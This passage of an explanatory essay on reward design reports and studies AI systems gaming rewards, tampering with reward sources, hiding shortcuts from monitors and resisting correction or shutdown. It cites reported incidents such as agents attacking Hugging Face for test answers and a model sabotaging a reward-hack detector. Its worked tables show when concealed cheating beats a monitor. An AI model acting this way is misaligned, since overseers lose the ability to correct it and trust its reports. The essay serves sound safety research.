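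The players in that experiment knew what they had to find out. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, is closer to what Gopnik has in mind, because the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. A high score would show that a program can work out an unfamiliar game, but it wouldn't refute the stone soup argument if the program had learned from human text beforehand. It also wouldn't show that the program could set its own goals, since a designer chose each game's goal.

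Gopnik's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about starting points. The learners that started from scratch, in Crafter and in the OIST simulation, needed a great deal of practice to master a very small world. The Eko agents learned useful things about a new place in 30 hours, but their model had already been trained on far more text than any child will read. None of these systems combines a child's modest amount of experience with a child's range of abilities.

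### New skills, year after year

Few of these results bear on whether a machine can keep learning for years, because nearly all the experiments had a fixed list of things to learn. Crafter has a limited number of achievements, the Cambridge networks had 20 tasks and the OIST robots had 180 commands. In Crafter, the empowerment of both people and programs was still rising late in the study, so they may have had more to learn, but the game limits how much.

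A common way of scoring such learners can also hide that they have lost skills they once learned. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, includes a separate test for learners that get no reward from the game. Such a learner may stop repeating a task after doing it a few times, so the score favors breadth by using a geometric mean of the success rates. For example, a learner that succeeds half the time at each of two tasks gets a plain geometric mean of 50 percent, while a learner with success rates of 99 percent and 1 percent gets about 10 percent. But the success rates cover all the rounds of training, so a learner also gets credit for skills it has since lost.

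Agents that learn from self-generated reward can lose skills. Pathak and colleagues' Mario-playing agent got worse at a level after its curiosity reward ran out. Researchers also restarted the Eko agents every hour to keep them active, whereas a child who gets bored with one game usually finds another.

*机器人在北京上“幼儿园”* (陈, 2026) describes a "robot kindergarten" that the company Tashan Technology set up with Richard Sutton's team to let robots learn more continuously. It began in Beijing in September 2026. More than ten robots, covered in electronic skin and strengthened to survive falls, explore an area full of soft objects such as ball-pit balls. The robots can reward themselves when their surroundings give no immediate feedback. In another area, they are meant to learn by watching one another and to carry large objects together without instructions.

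At China's more than 70 robot training grounds, by contrast, robots mostly imitate human demonstrations. Hou Guangdong, a vice president of the company, says the kindergarten is still exploratory and that its plans will change as the technology develops.

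## Is a system safer with outside rewards or with its own?

The robots in the Beijing kindergarten can reward themselves when nobody gives them feedback. This lets them keep learning, but it gives their makers less control over what they learn. With an outside reward, people can correct a system by changing what they reward. A self-generated reward removes this way of correcting the system, and people may be unable to change its goals. However, an outside reward gives a system that seeks reward a reason to take control of the reward's source.

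### Tampering with the reward

*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces or delivers the reward signal. Most reward hacking leaves that process intact. For example, the Gran Turismo program that followed another car to collect progress rewards exploited a badly chosen rule that still worked as written. In a school, tampering would be altering the grade records, rather than taking easy courses to get better grades.

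In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that gives an agent control over its own inputs. They compared four agents:

- A *reinforcement-learning* agent seeks inputs that contain a high reward.
- A *goal-seeking* agent seeks inputs that show it has reached its goal.
- A *prediction-seeking* agent seeks inputs that it can predict.
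- A *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to learn as much as it can about its environment.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. The reinforcement-learning agent has every reason to use the box because its success depends only on its inputs, as *Delusion box* explains. An agent that chooses its own inputs can also make them look like success or make them easy to predict. But it learns nothing about the world from them, so the box is useless to an agent that seeks knowledge.

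Ring and Orseau then made the agent's own code part of the environment, so that other things could change or destroy it. Under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like one whose only task was to survive. Once it can give itself the maximum reward, the only threat to that reward is interference with its code.

A self-generated reward doesn't necessarily prevent tampering. The prediction-seeking agent needs no score from outside, but the box can still satisfy it. Animals have the same weakness, since they will work for saccharin or for electrical stimulation of the brain. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box, but that doesn't make it safe, because nothing in its reward discourages experiments that harm people.

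### When tampering pays

Suppose a system earns a reward of 0.9 per step for honest work. If it tampers instead, it earns nothing for the 50 steps that tampering takes, then the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

| Total steps | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 500 | 450 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 950 |

Over T steps, honest work earns 0.9T and tampering earns T − 50, so tampering earns more only if the system plans more than 500 steps ahead. If the system runs forever and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, tampering earns more when γ⁵⁰ > 0.9, or when γ is above about 0.998.

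Raising the reward for honest work makes tampering less attractive. If honest work earned 0.99 per step, tampering would earn more in total only after 5,000 steps. The risk of failure also discourages tampering. If people shut the system down after a failed attempt, so that it earns nothing more, tampering in the 1,000-step case needs a success rate of about 95 percent for its expected reward to match the 900 from honest work.

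One way to make a system safer is to limit how far ahead it plans. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a learner called BoMAI, which tries to maximize reward only within a short episode. It interacts with a human operator in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The learner gains nothing from influence over the outside world because it can't use that influence before the episode ends. The proposal is theoretical, and no computer could run its algorithm as written.

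Steven Byrnes, who described the brain as having a small part that steers and a large part that learns, thinks a short horizon gives up too much, because a system that can't pursue long-term goals can't run a company or carry out a research program, and people will want AI to do both. In the example, a system that planned only 100 steps ahead would also have no reason to start an honest project whose reward would come after 200 steps.

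### Would a trained system want its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced learner would probably try to intervene in its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that sends the number to the learner. The learner's past experience fits at least two hypotheses. Its reward could depend on the state of the world, or only on the number it receives. The two have always matched, so the learner can find out which hypothesis is right only by making them differ. If the test takes little effort and control over the number would bring a large reward, a rational learner has a reason to try it.

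The conclusion assumes that the learner forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, plans rationally under uncertainty, has some way of intervening, and has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis about the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add that such a learner would keep gathering resources to protect its reward, since there is always some small risk of losing it. It could then compete with people for those resources.

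In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejected the idea that a trained system will normally have reward as its goal. In Turner's view, reward shapes the system during training. When an action brings reward, the algorithm strengthens the connections that led to that action. A robot rewarded for putting away toys might come to want tidy rooms, or just to pick up small objects, without wanting the reward itself.

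The corridor example supports this. Its learner raises the value of a cell only after a walk through that cell turns out well. A learner that had never tampered with its reward would therefore not place a high value on tampering, however much reward it would bring. Byrnes makes a similar point about addictive drugs. Many people know that such a drug would feel very good, but avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Trying it may change their minds, but until then they act on what they already want.

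Turner's reply is convincing against the claim that every reinforcement learner seeks its own reward, but less reassuring about what the learner will want instead. Byrnes imagines a system that is rewarded whenever someone presses a button. The system would probably come to want the button pressed, and would try to take control of it if it could. This might happen even if the system never thought about the reward signal. A system that can predict its reward and chooses its plans by that prediction is also closer to the learner that Cohen and colleagues describe than to the one in the corridor.

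Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to test such arguments with measurements, using a formula for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. If Turner is right, researchers should be able to predict a trained model's habits from what training strengthened, without assuming that the model wants reward.

### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments show that training models on a score can make them interfere with it more. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained models on tasks where breaking the rules could raise their scores. On one task, the score measured real output. Training made the models do more real work, but they also used resources without permission much more often. On another, the score depended on what the models reported about their repairs. Their scores approached the maximum while the repairs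 got worse.

Much of this behavior was already present before training, which fits Turner's view that reward strengthens existing habits. On some tasks, however, the researchers saw violations only after training. The models may still have tried them occasionally before. The researchers used 48 attempts for each condition, and a behavior that occurs in 1 percent of attempts has about a 62 percent chance of not appearing in that many.

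A much larger case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with their usual safeguards off. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) summarizes the incident. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, where they looked for the test's solutions and details of its scorer. They also discussed altering the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no earlier OpenAI model had solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

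This was an evaluation, so the agents apparently had no reward to collect. They pursued a high score anyway, probably because earlier training had rewarded persistence and success. This fits Turner's claim that reward acts by shaping a system, but it also shows that a system shaped this way can target the scorer.

Researchers disagree about how far such habits spread. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that had learned to cheat in real coding environments went on to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to write a program to detect reward hacking, the model in the main experiment tried to sabotage it in 12 percent of trials. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a 2026 reproduction with open models by the UK AI Security Institute. Those models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior appeared only in some models and some runs.

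### A penalty for being caught

The obvious remedy, a lower reward for cheating or lying, can apply only when the reward function detects the behavior. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is therefore in practice a penalty for being caught lying. A system can avoid the penalty by being honest or by lying more skillfully.

Hochberg uses a simple model to work out when a system gains by hiding its cheating. Suppose a finished task adds 1 to the system's total, honest work lowers the total by 0.2, cheating lowers it by 0.05, and hiding the cheating lowers it by another 0.1. A monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of hidden cheating, and cheating that it catches earns no reward.

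| Action | Average gain without penalty | Average gain with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The penalty works on tasks the system is sure it can solve, where honesty now earns the most reward. On impossible tasks, it replaces open cheating with hidden cheating. In this example, the monitor would have to catch more than 85 percent of hidden cheating to prevent that. A system that isn't sure whether a task is solvable will also do better by hiding its cheating if it thinks the task has more than about a 31 percent chance of being impossible.

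The people running the training may not notice the problem, because the monitor detects less cheating whether the system has stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Hochberg compares this to an experiment with digital organisms. A researcher tested the organisms and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it.

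Google saw something similar in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

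*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model.

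Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, adds that this kind of training can change how a system interprets rules. A safety rule is useful evidence about what people want. But if breaking the rule brings more reward on average, even after penalties, training favors treating it as an obstacle. More training can then make the system less safe, because it gets better at avoiding the monitor.

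Outside correction can still be useful despite these problems. Hochberg finds that two other remedies needn't favor hiding. One is to remove the reward for cheating altogether, for example by fixing the flaw that allowed it, and the other is to reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In the example above, a reward of 0.6 for a correct report would be more than the 0.55 from hidden cheating but less than the 0.8 from solving a solvable task.

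OpenAI now rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an example during training, so that the models don't learn to fool those monitors. This limits how much people can use an outside reward to correct a system, because penalizing all the misbehavior they detect may gradually leave them unable to detect it.

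Instructions can help more than penalties. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on coding tasks where a test contradicted the written specification. Five cheated, in 88 percent of the relevant trials. When the researchers added one sentence saying whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 trials, and the models reported the conflict in 279 of them. Much of this cheating therefore came from unclear priorities, though the result may not apply to a system with a strong reason to ignore its instructions.

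*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Whether this means they are more honest depends partly on how well the tests detect hidden cheating. Hochberg suggests comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If the training monitor finds less cheating over time but the independent one doesn't, the system has probably learned to hide it.

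### Rewards that people can't change

One possible solution to tampering is to have the system judge its plans by its present reward function, even for a future in which that function has changed. Tom Everitt and colleagues analyzed designs of this kind. In the 1,000-step example, the present function counts work, so a system that tampers and then stops working would get 0 for every later step, however high the altered number. Tampering would no longer earn 950, while honest work would still earn 900, so the system has no reason to tamper.

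But the same reasoning can give the system a reason to resist correction. Suppose its owners plan to change its reward after 500 steps so that it does a different job. Under its present reward function, it would earn 0.9 × 500 = 450 by accepting the change, but 0.9 × 950 = 855 if it could prevent the change by giving up 50 steps of work.

Everitt and colleagues found a way around this as well. The system can plan as if its current reward function will stay in force, even though people might change it. It then has no incentive to prevent the change, and once the change is made, it plans with the new function. This works in theory for a system with a separate planner and a reward function that engineers can inspect, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a large trained network will plan this way. The solution also doesn't stop a system from giving its reward function false information about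 the world.

Self-generated rewards make a system harder to correct, but how much harder depends on the reward. If a robot has a homeostatic reward, the engineer who chose its targets can stop the robot and choose new ones, as long as the robot doesn't prevent it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner resumes learning from its caregiver whenever the caregiver returns. A system that invents its own goals may have no comparable setting for people to adjust.

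Empowerment, which measures how many different results a system can bring about, is a particularly worrying reward in a system that can affect the wider world. If someone switches the system off, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A system that maximizes empowerment and can foresee being switched off therefore has a direct reason to prevent it. A simulated cart that balances a pole cannot interfere with its off switch, but a more capable system might.

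### Rewards grounded in the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a reward that falls between human ratings and a wholly self-generated reward. Today, an expert often rates a chatbot's advice before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton object that this limits the system to ideas the expert already appreciates. They would instead reward the system for the results of its advice. For a cake recipe, the reward would depend on whether people enjoyed the cake, and for a new material, on its measured strength.

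Such a reward still comes from outside the whole system, but it depends on an action's results instead of a person's opinion of the action. Since no single measurement represents everything people want, Silver and Sutton add a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user says "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The network then adjusts the combination based on how satisfied the user reports being.

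According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton think learning from continuous experience could make AI safer, because a system could detect unintended consequences and adjust. In Silver's example, a system makes too many paperclips, and people's distress changes its reward before it covers the world with them.

Byrnes considers this proposal dangerous for a very capable system. A system that maximized someone's fitness measurements could force them to exercise all day, or falsify the measurements. Adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination leads to something like this. The user's satisfaction is another outside reward, so the system could gain by controlling what the user reports. In the paperclip example, the system might foresee that distressed people would change its reward, and stop them.

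Byrnes agrees that engineers can fix many such problems today by watching what a system does, changing the reward and training it again. This works as long as the system can't anticipate the correction and plan around it. Byrnes also accepts that current language models often learn decent behavior from human writing. The criticism is mainly about future systems that learn nearly everything from reward, so it doesn't show that grounded rewards are harmful in today's models.

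Silver and Sutton present their reward network as a sketch and acknowledge that other approaches are possible. The network resolves the complaint that human raters limit what a system can discover. But it doesn't solve reward tampering, because a capable system might learn to control any measurement that people can read.

### A few lasting wants

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because human brains also learn from reward and some people are kind. He has worked on the problem for years and says nobody, including himself, has a good plan for finding one. Anthony Zador, who estimated how much information fits in a genome, also looks to the brain for a solution.

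In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Zador argues that a small set of wants in biological brains has lasting control over a much larger thinking system. But Zador thinks the effects of language models' final training for helpful and harmless behavior are too easy to remove.

Zador distinguishes between knowing and caring. A system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." When another agent urged it to continue, the first agent dropped its objection and went back to work. By Zador's definitions, it knew the action was harmful but didn't care, or didn't care enough to stop.

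Some neuroscience supports this. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain's steering system as much less able to rewire than the cortex. So a person can learn a new language or change religion and still get hungry. If engineers could build a concern for people into a similarly stable part of an AI system, later training might not remove it so easily.

Hunger is an encouraging example of a want that lasts, but it is much simpler than concern for other people. The body can measure its own energy, but no known sensor measures whether an action respects someone's wishes. Byrnes has tried to work out how the brain produces compassion, but has only a partial hypothesis.

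Even lasting desires don't always lead to the behavior evolution favored. People use contraception, which separates the reward of sex from having children. Some take medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effects of opioids, changing their own rewards to suit their other goals. An AI system that changed its own rewards could likewise weaken a desire its designers meant to be permanent.

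A lasting want also makes mistakes harder to fix. Someone who eats too much can't decide to stop being hungry, and a system with a badly chosen permanent want could be just as hard to correct. Engineers would therefore need to test a built-in want while they could still change it, and hidden misbehavior would be a problem for those tests, as it is for the monitors in Hochberg's model.
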